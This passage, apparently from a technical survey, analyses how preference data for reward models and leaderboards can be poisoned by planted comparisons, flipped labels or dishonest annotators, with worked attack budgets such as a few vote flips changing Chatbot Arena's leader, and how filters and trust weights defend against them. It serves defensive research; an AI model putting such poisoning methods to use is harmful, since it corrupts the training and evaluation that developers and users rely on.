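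Redescending losses are also vulnerable to attackers who can write responses. These losses discount a planted comparison only if it contradicts a preference the reward model has already learned. If the two responses differ hugely in a feature to which the model gives no weight yet, such as a phrase that honest responses never contain, the reward gap is zero and the planted label is not discounted. The label's effect then grows with the size of the difference. Hung and colleagues assume that features are uncorrupted, and suggest adding a separate weight for outlying ones.

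### Square loss

With κ = 1, the Hölder-DPO loss is (1 − σ(g))² − 1. Apart from the constant, this is the square loss,

Σ (σ(θ·x) − y)².

The square loss is therefore also redescending. Because it is at most 1 per comparison, it allows a simple guarantee under Huber contamination of labels, even for nonlinear reward models.

Suppose there are unlimited data. Let p be the honest probability on some comparison, p′ the probability after contamination, and m the model's prediction. The contamination can move the probability by at most ε, so |p′ − p| ≤ ε. Predicting m instead of p changes the expected square loss by

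(m − p)² − 2(m − p)(p′ − p).

If the model can predict p everywhere, the best fit's average loss can't be higher than the average loss from predicting p. The average of (m − p)² is therefore at most 2ε times the average of |m − p|. Since the average of |m − p| can't exceed the root-mean-square of m − p, that root-mean-square is at most 2ε.

Weng and colleagues prove the finite-sample version. For linear models, the root-mean-square error is of order ε + √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. They leave open whether the ordinary logistic loss has a similar guarantee for general models, because a single contradiction can make that loss arbitrarily large.

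An adaptive attacker can concentrate its flips on a few comparisons and move p′ much further from p there. The root-mean-square of p′ − p can then be as large as √ε, and the same argument gives an error of at most 2√ε. Dividing either bound by γ gives a bound on the error in reward gaps, provided that both the honest and the fitted gaps stay between −B and B. For B = 2, Huber contamination of 1% of the labels could cause an error of up to 0.19 in the reward gaps.

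These guarantees apply to the lowest point of the loss, which training may not find. In the 750–250 dataset with 50 planted losses, the square loss is lowest at θ = 1.10, where the planted records have almost no effect, but it also has a local minimum at θ = 0. DPO training starts at θ = 0, because the new policy equals the old one and every implicit gap is zero, and gradient descent would stay there. The ordinary loss also gives θ = 0 on these data. Reaching the better answer at θ = 1.10 requires a better starting point, such as a fit to trusted comparisons or to data from which a filter has removed extreme feature differences.

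### What the papers prove

The guarantees below are error rates, gradient bounds or statements about influence. None of these papers proves a breakdown point for its method in any of the three senses used here (reversal, implosion, or error above a stated size).

| Method | Adversary assumed | Must the learner know ε? | Proved error rate | Proved breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood (Croux and colleagues) | Adds records with outlying features | No | None | None for the fit; 25% for the centre and spread behind its weights |
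| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K (Yang and colleagues) | Flips any K labels | An upper limit on K | Gradient error of order K/N for Trim-K; dividing by the curvature bounds the error in θ | None |
| Trimmed likelihood (Mandal and colleagues) | Adaptive; changes labels and responses | Yes | Slightly worse than ε/ξ, for θ | None; the guarantee requires ε ≤ ξ/5 |
| R³M (Bukharin and colleagues) | Shifts the log-odds of some labels by a limited amount | No | √ε + √(d/n) for reward gaps, but with the cap inactive | None |
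| Known flip rate in the predictions (Weng and colleagues) | Random flips only | Yes, the exact rate | √(d/n)/(1 − 2q), for probabilities | None |
| Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa and colleagues) | Flips labels that are very unlikely to be honest | No | None; influence vanishes for extreme contradictions | None |
| γ-logistic regression (Hung and colleagues) | Flips labels at rates that may depend on the features | No | None under corruption | None |
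| Square loss (Weng and colleagues) | Huber contamination of labels, ε < 1/2 | No | ε + √(d/n), for probabilities | None |

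## What do filtering and robust mean estimation add in high dimensions?

A rule that drops comparisons with long feature differences can't catch a planted comparison whose feature difference is ordinary in length but extreme in one direction. To catch it, a method has to check for anomalies in all of the infinitely many directions.

These methods come from a simpler problem, estimating the mean of many vectors after an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of them. The gradient of a reward model's loss is the mean of the gradients for individual comparisons, so the same methods can be used to estimate it during training.

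### Why medians fail

Suppose each honest record has d = 10,000 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one feature, the median works well because planted records that make up 5% of the data can move it by at most 0.066.

Taking the median of each feature separately is the obvious extension, but it can do worse than the ordinary mean, which has no protection against attack. Suppose an attacker plants records that equal 1 in every feature. Each median moves by 0.066, which over 10,000 features adds up to a distance of 100 × 0.066, or 6.6, while the ordinary mean moves by only 5. Checking the lengths of records doesn't help, because the planted records have length 100, which is also the typical length of an honest record.

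The coordinate-wise median can be wrong by about ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, has an error of the same order. Tukey's median combines the medians along every direction and keeps the error to order ε for Gaussian data, whatever the number of features, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a substitute that uses a finite set of directions, but the number of directions still grows exponentially with d.

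### The filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives a way around this. Planted records can move the mean far only if they mostly shift it in the same direction, and then they increase the variance in that direction. If a fraction ε of the records moves the mean by δ, those records must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. In the example, the variance along the direction in which all features rise together is 476 instead of 1. A standard eigenvector calculation finds the direction of largest variance without testing directions one by one.

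For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows:

1. Remove records that are much farther from the others than an honest record could plausibly be.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining records.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
4. If the difference is at most of order ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean in that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are several times as many records as a Gaussian distribution would produce, remove them, and go back to step 2.

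The cutoff in step 5 ensures that only about a quarter of the removed records are honest. Each round therefore leaves the data cleaner, and the filter returns the mean once no planted records are left, if not sooner. In the example, the honest records lie about 5 below the corrupted mean in the suspicious direction and the planted ones 95 above it, so one round removes all the planted records.

The filter can miss some planted records and still estimate the mean well. Records planted in random directions may look exactly like honest ones, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if no direction has variance above 1 + λ, the error in the mean is at most order √(ελ), plus an error that the adversary could cause by deleting honest records alone. If ε = 0.05 and the filter accepts variances up to 1.15, records planted at a single point can be at most about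 2 standard deviations from the honest mean, so they move the mean by at most about 0.10.

When the honest data have bounded variance but may not be Gaussian, step 5 has no known tail to use for comparison. The filter can instead remove records at random, with a probability that rises with their squared distance along the suspicious direction. On average, this removes at least as many planted records as honest ones. The filter can also reduce the records' weights instead of removing them, but Diakonikolas and Kane report that this tends to be slower because each planted record may take a separate round to eliminate.

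The table compares the methods for 10,000 features and 5% corruption. The numbers leave out constant factors, which the theorems mostly don't specify.

| Method | Order of error | d = 10,000, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | ε√d | 5 |
| Filter, variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 |
| Filter, Gaussian data with known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.087 |
| Tukey's median, Gaussian data | ε | 0.05 |

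No estimator can improve on an error of order √ε if all we know is that the variance is bounded. An honest distribution could place 5% of its records 4.5 standard deviations out on one side, which would add about 1 to the variance and 0.22 to the mean, and nobody could tell those records from planted ones.

### Filtering the gradients

*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) replaces the average gradient at each step of gradient descent with a robust estimate. It uses an estimator from Lai, Rao and Vempala instead of the filter. This estimator splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes an ordinary mean over the low-variance half, where planted records can do little harm, and repeats the procedure on the other half.

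For logistic regression with unlimited data, they prove an error in θ of order √(ε log d), times a factor that grows as the loss flattens. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, √(ε log d) is 0.68. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* extends the approach to the matrix of second derivatives, which Newton's method uses to choose its steps. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows more generally that robust gradients lead to robust regression, though not necessarily with the smallest possible error.

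Estimating a robust gradient at every step takes a lot of computation. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead filters the data after ordinary training. It computes each record's gradient at the fitted parameters, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It scores each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction, removes the records that score above a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, and retrains. It repeats these steps until the gradients no longer vary too much in any direction.

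Sever succeeds on the example where the trimmed fit failed. In that example, 50 planted losses with a feature difference of 10 bring a 750–250 preference to θ = 0. At that point, every honest gradient is 0.5 or −0.5, and every planted gradient is −5. Honest records therefore score 0.25 and planted records score 25, so a random cutoff has a 99% chance of removing all the planted records and no honest ones. Retraining after that removal gives the honest θ of 1.10.

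Sever is guaranteed to reach a point where the true average gradient is at most of order s√ε, where s is the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any direction. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features. For logistic loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the expected loss is within about ε^(1/4) of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weak for a reward model, because ε^(1/4) is 0.47 at ε = 0.05, while a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69.

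The experiments are more encouraging. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features and added outliers equal to 1% of the data. The classifier's error was 3% without outliers. Under each method's worst attack, it was 7.3% with Sever and between 13% and 20% with the alternatives, one of which was to remove the records with the largest loss. Removing high-loss records often fails because planted records that agree with one another pull the fit towards themselves, which lowers their loss.

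With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some planted emails were classified correctly at first, so they had zero gradient and Sever couldn't detect them until it had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error on the hardest attacks to 7.4% or less.

### Cleaning the features before the fit

Mandal and colleagues filter the feature differences instead of the gradients, after randomly splitting the comparisons into three equal parts. They robustly estimate the covariance of the feature differences from the first part and use this estimate to rescale the second, so that honest differences have variance close to 1 in every direction. They then filter the rescaled data and pass the remaining comparisons to the trimmed likelihood fit. The third part is used to train the policy.

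Filtering can greatly weaken an attacker who writes responses. For example, if feature differences are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and the honest θ has length 1, the honest labels pull the fit towards the true preference with an average gradient of 0.207 at θ = 0. An attacker could plant 1% of the comparisons, with differences 65 standard deviations out in the preferred direction, and label them as losses. These would pull the other way with a gradient of 0.325, enough to reverse the preference, but they would also raise the variance in that direction to about 43. A filter that accepts variances only up to 1.1 would limit the planted differences to 3.3 standard deviations, which reduces their pull to 0.017, or 8% of the honest one.

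The filter can also remove honest comparisons that involve a rare feature. If the two responses differ in some feature in only 1% of comparisons, rescaling puts those comparisons 10 standard deviations from the mean. A filter tuned to Gaussian data would treat them as outliers and might delete most of the evidence about that feature. The condition ξ ≥ 5ε in Mandal and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, because it requires every direction to have good coverage relative to the attacker's budget.

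### What filtering does against flipped labels

An attacker who only flips labels doesn't change the features, so a filter that uses only features will keep and remove the same comparisons as before the attack. Filtering gradients could do better, since a flip shifts a comparison's gradient by its feature difference x. How much better depends on how far flips can move the average gradient.

If the feature differences x are Gaussian, we can calculate how far the attacker can move the average gradient. To move it as far as possible in some direction v, the attacker flips the comparisons with the largest |x·v|. For ε = 0.05, these are the ones beyond z = 1.96 standard deviations. Flipping them shifts the average by at most 2φ(z) = 0.117, where φ is the standard normal density. The shift can be smaller because some of those labels already favour the attacker. For small ε, the bound is about ε√(2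 log(1/ε)).

| Labels flipped | Largest shift in the average gradient | Filter's error, ε√log(1/ε) | ε√d for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.029 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.117 | 0.087 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.206 | 0.152 | 10 |

Flips can shift an unprotected average by an amount of the same order as the error the filter's guarantee allows. The small differences between the second and third columns are not meaningful, because the filter's figures omit an unknown constant. The shift and the error bound are also of the same order without the Gaussian assumption. If the feature differences have variance at most 1 in every direction, flips can shift the average gradient by at most √ε, and the filter's guarantee is also of order √ε. The errors of order ε√d that made filtering necessary arise only when the attacker can choose the features.

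Flips can still do serious damage. If the honest θ has length 1, flipping 5% of the labels can give an irrelevant feature a weight of roughly 0.5.

A gradient filter is least useful when an attack has succeeded completely. At θ = 0 every gradient is x/2 or −x/2, depending on the label, and both contribute (x·v)²/4 to the variance. If flipped labels have brought the fit to zero, Sever's scores depend only on the features and carry no information about which labels are false.

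Away from θ = 0, some flipped labels can be detected from their gradients. A label that contradicts a reward gap of g contributes e^g times as much to the gradient variance as an average honest label on the same comparison. The ratio is 148 for a gap of 5, but only 2.7 for a gap of 1. A gradient filter might therefore catch false labels on easy comparisons if the fitted θ is still roughly right, but it will miss those on near-ties.

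One experiment by Prasad and colleagues fits this pattern. They reconstructed photographs of faces partly hidden by random blocks, so only the responses (the pixel values) were corrupted. Robust gradients gave an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for ordinary least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. Uncorrupted pixels follow the model closely, so a hidden one stands out, but preference labels are much noisier. In their logistic regression test, they flipped the labels of one class but also greatly enlarged its features, so the test doesn't show how the method handles flips alone.

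There is still some room to improve on the ordinary fit. With Gaussian features and an honest θ of length 1, an attacker who flips the most influential comparisons needs about 10% of the labels to bring the ordinary fit to zero. The attacker needs about 17.5% to make the data look exactly as if annotators were indifferent, which would defeat every estimator. After the 10% attack, all comparisons with a gap above about 1.56 favour the wrong response, while those with smaller gaps still mostly favour the right one. No linear reward would produce this pattern. A trimmed fit could exploit it if its search found the right subset, but a test of the variance at θ = 0 can't detect it.

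### An error rate is not a breakdown point

An error of order √ε shows how the estimate improves as corruption becomes rare, but not whether the method still works at 10% or 30% corruption. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their result for the filter when ε is "sufficiently small", and Prasad and colleagues' theorem for logistic regression requires ε to be below a constant they don't specify.

Their result for linear regression is more informative. The tolerated fraction is proportional to (smallest variance/largest variance)²/log d, where the variances are those of the features in different directions. If the smallest variance is a tenth of the largest, the guarantee covers only a hundredth as much corruption as it would if the variances were equal. In simulations, training converged more slowly as contamination increased, and it broke down above a certain level, where the parameters stayed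 at their starting values. For a reward model that starts at θ = 0, this would be an implosion because θ would remain at zero.

Chen and colleagues establish a threshold of one half for linear regression. Their adversary can replace responses with any numbers, but it can't choose which responses are corrupted, since these are random, and it can't change the features. For any corrupted fraction ε below one half, they give a polynomial-time algorithm whose prediction error approaches order sε√log(1/ε) as data accumulate, where s is the noise in the honest responses. Their simpler algorithm alternates between least squares and reweighting the data so that no direction has too much variance. For high corruption rates they need sum-of-squares programming, which takes much more computation. At one half, no method can succeed because the honest rule and a planted one are indistinguishable.

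They also prove that minimising a convex loss can't match this. In their counterexample, the error of any such fit grows with the range of the true responses, even when the noise is small.

Honest preference labels are split, so malicious labels can produce a tie before they make up half of the total. If the honest split is 75–25, one third is enough. The threshold of one half applies when responses are numbers with little noise, because the honest ones cluster around the right value and remain the largest consistent group until half of all responses are false.

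### Limits from computation and data

For Gaussian data, the filter's error exceeds the theoretical minimum of order ε by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is only 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001. If the adversary can only add records, a more elaborate filter removes this factor in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and Kane report that if the adversary can also delete honest records, any statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that learns about the data only through approximate averages, needs more than polynomial time to improve on ε√log(1/ε). This lower bound covers most known approaches but not all algorithms.

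Data requirements are a bigger obstacle for reward models. The Gaussian guarantee needs on the order of d/ε² records. For 4,096 features, that is 1.6 million comparisons at ε = 0.05 and 41 million at ε = 0.01. The bounded-variance guarantee needs about d/ε, or 82,000 and 410,000, up to logarithmic factors. With too few records, chance alone makes the variance look abnormal. In 10,000 honest Gaussian records with 4,096 features, the largest variance in any direction is about 2.7, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A filter can therefore miss a moderate group of planted records, because the variance they add is hard to distinguish from this chance excess.

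If training also adjusts the features, d becomes the number of trainable parameters, which can be in the billions. Sever's theorem formally covers such models because it doesn't require a convex loss, but it would need far more data than any preference dataset contains. A developer could instead filter only the last layer's gradients. This would catch comparisons that are unusual in the final features, but it wouldn't guarantee any limit on how much the attack had shaped those features earlier in training.

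## What if comparisons are sparse or come from a few annotators?

Filters detect unusual feature differences, but some preference data have no features. A leaderboard of language models, for example, gives each model its own score based only on comparisons. Such data can be drawn as a graph, with items as nodes and an edge between any two items that someone has compared. The amount of corruption the scores can withstand depends on the shape of this graph. If the records also show who supplied each label, a developer can look for dishonest annotators as well as false labels.

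### Only the number of wins counts

Giving each item its own score is a special case of the linear model. The feature difference x has a 1 for the first item, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, so θ is simply the list of scores. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, write the Bradley–Terry fit for leaderboards in this form. The gradient for item i then becomes

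(wins of i) − Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where the sum runs over all of i's comparisons and j is the opponent in each. At the fit, this is zero for every item, so each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The labels therefore affect the scores only through the win totals. Given who met whom and how often, it makes no difference which opponents an item beat. Least-squares scores have a similar property. In HodgeRank, a method that Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, study as a target for attackers, they depend only on each item's wins minus its losses.

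Suppose annotators compare three answers, A, B and C, 100 times per pair:

| | A against B | B against C | A against C | Wins for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent labels | 60–40 | 60–40 | 60–40 | 120, 100, 80 |
| Contradictory labels | 90–10 | 90–10 | 30–70 | 120, 100, 80 |

Both datasets give scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27. In the contradictory one, A beats B and B beats C by nine to one, yet C beats A. Someone may have tampered with these labels, but you can't tell from the scores.

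If the consistent dataset also includes a fourth answer, D, which annotators compare only with C, and each wins five of their ten comparisons, D gets the same score as C, −0.27. An attacker who flips one of D's losses raises its score to 0.13, above B's. A second flip raises it to 0.58, above A's. Moving C ahead of A by flipping labels between those two takes 21 flips. C and D start with the same score, but C appears in 210 comparisons and D in only ten. When an item's comparisons are close to evenly split, each flip moves its score by about 4/m, where m is the number of comparisons it appears in.

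If every response appears in just one comparison, the graph consists of separate pairs. Each label then drives the estimated reward gap for its pair to infinity, and no other label can offset it. Reward models avoid this because their shared features let comparisons on one prompt correct the effect of a false label on another.

### How many corrupted pairs can a graph withstand?

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) consider an adversary that knows the true scores and can add, delete or alter pairs. They count the number of corrupted pairs rather than corrupted labels. They also assume unlimited honest comparisons, so the preference probability observed for every uncorrupted pair is exactly the true one.

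The most efficient attack splits the items into two groups and adds a constant to every reward in one of them. Differences in reward within each group stay the same, so the attacker has to falsify only the compared pairs that span the two groups. The corrupted data then fit the false rewards perfectly. In an example with five items and seven compared pairs, Agarwal and colleagues falsify three pairs, which raises the lowest-scoring item to second place and drops the highest-scoring one to third.

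The true scores are provably recoverable if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, the honest pairs linking the groups outnumber the corrupted ones. For example, if only one pair joins answer D to the other answers, an attacker who controls that pair can put D anywhere in the ranking. Two public datasets, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos, also contain splits where one corrupted pair is enough to prevent recovery.

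Graphs in which each pair is equally likely to have been compared are much safer. For these, Agarwal and colleagues prove a sharp threshold of one quarter of each item's pairs. The threshold is one quarter because an attacker can divide the items into two equal groups and target only the pairs that cross between them. These make up about half of each item's pairs, and the attacker needs to corrupt only half of them.

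This threshold doesn't depend on how strongly annotators agree, because the theorem assumes we know the exact preference probability for each uncorrupted pair. But it gives no protection against an attacker who flips 1% of the labels on every pair, because that corrupts every pair.

Finding the corrupted pairs is harder than proving that the data identify them. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm looks for contradictions among the pairs, which can't be seen in win totals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any cycle multiply to 1. For the consistent labels above, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1.5, which chance could easily produce. For the contradictory labels they multiply to 189, so at least one of the three pairs must be wrong. The algorithm gives each pair a suspicion score so that the scores in every short contradictory cycle add up to at least 1.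 It then drops the pairs with the highest scores and fits the model to the rest.

The algorithm's guarantee holds only if at most log d/(125 log n) of each item's pairs are corrupted, where n is the number of items and d is the average number of opponents. This limit is never more than 0.8%. With 1,000 items, each item needs at least about 170 opponents for the guarantee to allow one corrupted pair per item. The algorithm did better than its guarantee in simulations with 50 items, where its error stayed level until the corruption rate became large. Two standard methods got steadily worse as corruption increased.

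*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) looks for contradictions across the whole table of pairwise comparisons at once. If every entry is an uncorrupted reward gap rᵢ − rⱼ, the table has rank 2, because each row is a combination of a constant row and the list of rewards. The method separates the observed table into a rank-2 part and a sparse part that should contain the corruption. It then ranks the items by how many others each one beats.

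The guarantee allows at most n/(1,024μ²) corrupted pairs per item, where n is the number of items. The constant μ is at least 1 and is larger when a few items have extreme scores. If the scores are evenly spaced, μ² is about 2, so the guarantee allows no corrupted pairs with fewer than about 2,000 items. With about 2,000 items, it also requires more than ten billion comparisons of every pair. When some pairs are missing, it covers only tiny changes to the remaining pairs.

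Here too, the experiments went better than the theory suggests. Nguyen and colleagues ranked 15 responses to one prompt and recovered the full table after corrupting 10% of the 105 pairs. They could recover it after 40% corruption if they first added 15 artificial responses that they assumed would lose to all the real ones. These added comparisons serve as trusted links because the attacker can't change them. However, they corrupted pairs at random, which is much milder than an attack on one split.

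### How few votes change a leaderboard

Huang and colleagues found that deleting one or two votes in 50,000 can change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extend their method to flipped and added votes. The method is approximate, so a better search might find that even fewer changes are enough.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions needed to change the top model | Flips needed | Unsurprising votes needed |
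|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 55K version | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM Judges version | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | Over 5% of votes |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | Over 5% of votes |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | Over 5% of votes |

In the last column, the attacker chooses which two models meet, but the model with the higher current score always wins. Nine such votes are enough to change the leader in the 55K dataset, although none looks suspicious. This works because a win counts as one, while the favourite's predicted chance of winning is slightly below one, so its score still rises when it wins.

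Reporting confidence intervals makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. In the 55K dataset, one flip swaps the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, and twelve flips place the lower-ranked model's entire 95% interval above the other's. Across the datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes to reverse the intervals this way as to swap the ranks alone.

### Five annotators in a hundred

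*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists spamming for money among the reasons crowd labels are unreliable. An annotator paid per label earns more by not reading the responses, because they can then label much faster than an honest annotator.

If five out of 100 annotators work ten times as fast as the rest, they produce 50 of every 145 labels, or 34%. If the honest annotators choose A over B 75% of the time and these five always choose B, A's share falls to 49%, so 5% of the annotators have reversed a clear preference. Capping everyone at the same number of labels would reduce the five to 5% of the data and leave A with 71%. A cap doesn't help if one person can open many accounts.

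In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) calculate how many more comparisons a learner needs when some annotators are dishonest and it relies on averages without tracking individuals. In their model, a share η of the annotators is faithful and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model with every preference reversed. The averages are the same as if honest labels had been flipped at random at a rate of 1 − η, so a learner who knows η can correct them. But the number of comparisons needed to find the K best items grows as 1/(2η − 1)². If 60% of annotators are faithful, the learner needs 25 times as many comparisons as it would if all were faithful. If the other 40% answered at random, it would need only 2.8 times as many.

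When η is unknown, Suh and colleagues prove that a number of comparisons that grows as 1/(2η − 1)⁴ is enough, which is a factor of 625 at η = 0.6. They don't know whether this many are necessary.

### Learning whom to trust, and whom to invert

Reversed labels are much less harmful if the learner knows which annotator gave each label. When honest annotators choose one response 75% of the time, an annotator who reverses preferences is only three times as likely as an honest one to choose the less popular response. But over 50 such comparisons, a reverser will on average choose the less popular response 25 more times than the popular one, which multiplies the odds that they are a reverser by 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. The learner can then be almost certain that the annotator is a reverser and flip their labels back.

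Shejole and colleagues do this by giving each annotator s a reliability βₛ between −1 and 1. The probability that the annotator prefers A to B is

σ(βₛ(r(A) − r(B))).

An ideal annotator has a reliability of 1, one who answers at random has 0, and one who reverses every preference has −1. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and the reliabilities. With the rewards held fixed, an annotator's reliability is proportional to the total reward of the responses they chose minus the total reward of those they rejected, so it becomes negative if they mostly chose worse ones. Unlike the earlier Crowd-BT method, the algorithm doesn't need questions with known answers to get started. The likelihood never falls from one step to the next, but the algorithm may converge to a solution that isn't the best fit.

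*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a neural reward model in place of separate item scores. It proves that the data determine the rewards and trust weights, up to a shift and a common scale, under two conditions. First, the comparisons by annotators with nonzero trust must link all the items into one connected graph. Second, these annotators must also form a connected graph, in which two annotators are linked if they have both labelled the same pair and its responses differ in reward.

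The common scale can be negative, so the data can't show which annotators are dishonest, as with an unknown flip rate. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with zero rewards and equal trust in all annotators. The first update follows the majority, and later updates raise the trust in annotators who agree with it.

In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed preferences, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversers, it found the wrong direction every time. When it started from large random rewards instead, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority. In tests with ten annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversers, and annotators who answered at random had little effect.

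These simulated annotators all did the same amount of work. If training draws from pooled labels, fast workers could determine the first update. If 5 of 100 annotators were malicious and worked twenty times as fast as the others, they would supply 51% of the labels, and the method could invert the honest labels.

Once the direction is right, a consistent reverser is more useful than a random annotator. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on 500 comparisons from two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reverser. Its average return was 533, compared with 263 when a third random annotator replaced the reverser. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The identifiability theorem doesn't apply to these experiments because no two annotators labelled the same pair, so only the shared reward network linked the annotators.

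### Annotators who lie only sometimes

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) considers dishonest annotators who can answer however they like, coordinate with one another, and see all the honest votes first. It shows that the error of Rank Centrality, a popular method that scores items by a random walk towards winners, doesn't vanish if any constant share of annotators is dishonest, even if they just always vote for the worse item.

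Their own algorithm asks randomly chosen voters to compare an item with all of its opponents. It adds up each voter's answers, counting some as positive and others as negative, and repeats this for every possible choice of signs. If more voters have totals far from the median than chance would explain, the algorithm removes those voters.

Datar and colleagues prove that the ranking error approaches zero as the problem grows, for any fixed share of dishonest voters below one half. At one half, no algorithm can succeed. On a single pair where 75% of honest voters choose the better response, one third of all voters can create a tie by always choosing the worse one. Doing this over many pairs would give them totals that an honest voter is unlikely to have, so they have to vote more like honest voters and do less damage.

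The algorithm needs many voters, however. For an item with 20 opponents, the theorem requires about 560 voters on each pair if 10% are dishonest, and 9,000 if 40% are. Even then, the error bound is uninformative because its constants are too large.

An annotator who lies only occasionally is hard to detect. With 20 opponents and 560 voters, the algorithm allows a voter's total to differ from the median by at least eight answers, so someone who lies about two or three opponents will usually pass. Trust weights have the same weakness. When Hosseini and colleagues tested an adversary who reversed preferences a quarter or half of the time, the adversary's trust weight ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method reduced the adversary's influence but didn't recover the information in the false labels.

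An attacker who targets one topic can be much harder to detect. Suppose an annotator gives 1,000 labels on 75–25 preferences and reverses only the 50 that concern that topic. The annotator would agree with the majority about 72.5% of the time instead of 75%, and about one honest annotator in thirty would score that low by chance. The attacker's trust weight would stay close to that of an honest annotator, so all 50 reversed labels would count almost fully. An attacker who knows that the system inverts labels could instead reverse every label except those on the target topic. Inversion would then correct the reversed labels but falsify the honest ones on the target topic.

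A separate trust weight for each topic would make such attacks easier to spot, though each weight would have to be estimated from fewer labels. Hosseini and colleagues leave this for future work. Separate weights would also increase the risk of mistaking sincere disagreement for dishonesty. If a minority of annotators prefers the other response on some topic, inverting their labels counts their votes for the view they oppose. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar concern about removing minority opinions as outliers, and suggest that developers review the entries their method changes.

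### When annotators want different things

Annotators with sincere but different preferences may have a reason to misreport them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) suppose that each of k annotators has their own reward function and that the developer wants to maximise the annotators' average reward. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by labelling dishonestly.

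They show that existing methods fail this test, and that with one of these methods, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, which is 5% for 20 labellers. The proof relies on a classic result that any strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can produce terrible outcomes for the group.

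They avoid this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method fits a separate reward function to each labeller and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward, given the uncertainty in these estimates. Suppose five labellers' honest weights on citing sources are −0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the first labeller exaggerates to −5, the mean falls from 0.3 to −0.6, but the median stays at 0.4. Exaggerating is easy when each labeller has a separate fit, because always choosing the response with fewer sources drives that labeller's weight to minus infinity.

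With finite data the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person, provided their comparisons cover every feature direction. The policy's loss is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, with further factors for coverage. With ten features and 1,000 labellers, the first term is 0.1, and the second falls to 0.1 only if each person supplies about a billion labels.

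Removing the incentive to lie doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm. If a majority of labellers are honest, the median still keeps each weight within the range of the honest labellers' fitted weights. But small errors in thousands of separate medians can add up to a large error in the reward.

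## How does error in the reward reach the trained policy?

Developers build a reward model to train a policy, the language model that people will eventually use. Training searches for responses with high estimated rewards, so it tends to find the ones the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore be accurate on almost all of its comparisons and still produce a bad policy.

### Why a small average error can do great harm

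Suppose a dataset compares many styles of response with one standard answer, and the reward model scores each style separately. The best style appears in 10% of the comparisons and beats the standard answer 75% of the time, so its reward is 1.10 higher than the standard answer's. A rare, bad style appears in 0.1% of the comparisons and wins only 25% of the time, so its reward is 1.10 lower. An attacker changes losses to wins in 51% of the rare style's comparisons. The rare style now wins 76% of the time, so its reward is 1.15 higher than the standard answer's, slightly above the best style's.

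This attack changes about 0.05% of the dataset, and the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps is only 0.07. But a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response will use only the rare style, and its true reward will be 2.20 below that of the best style.

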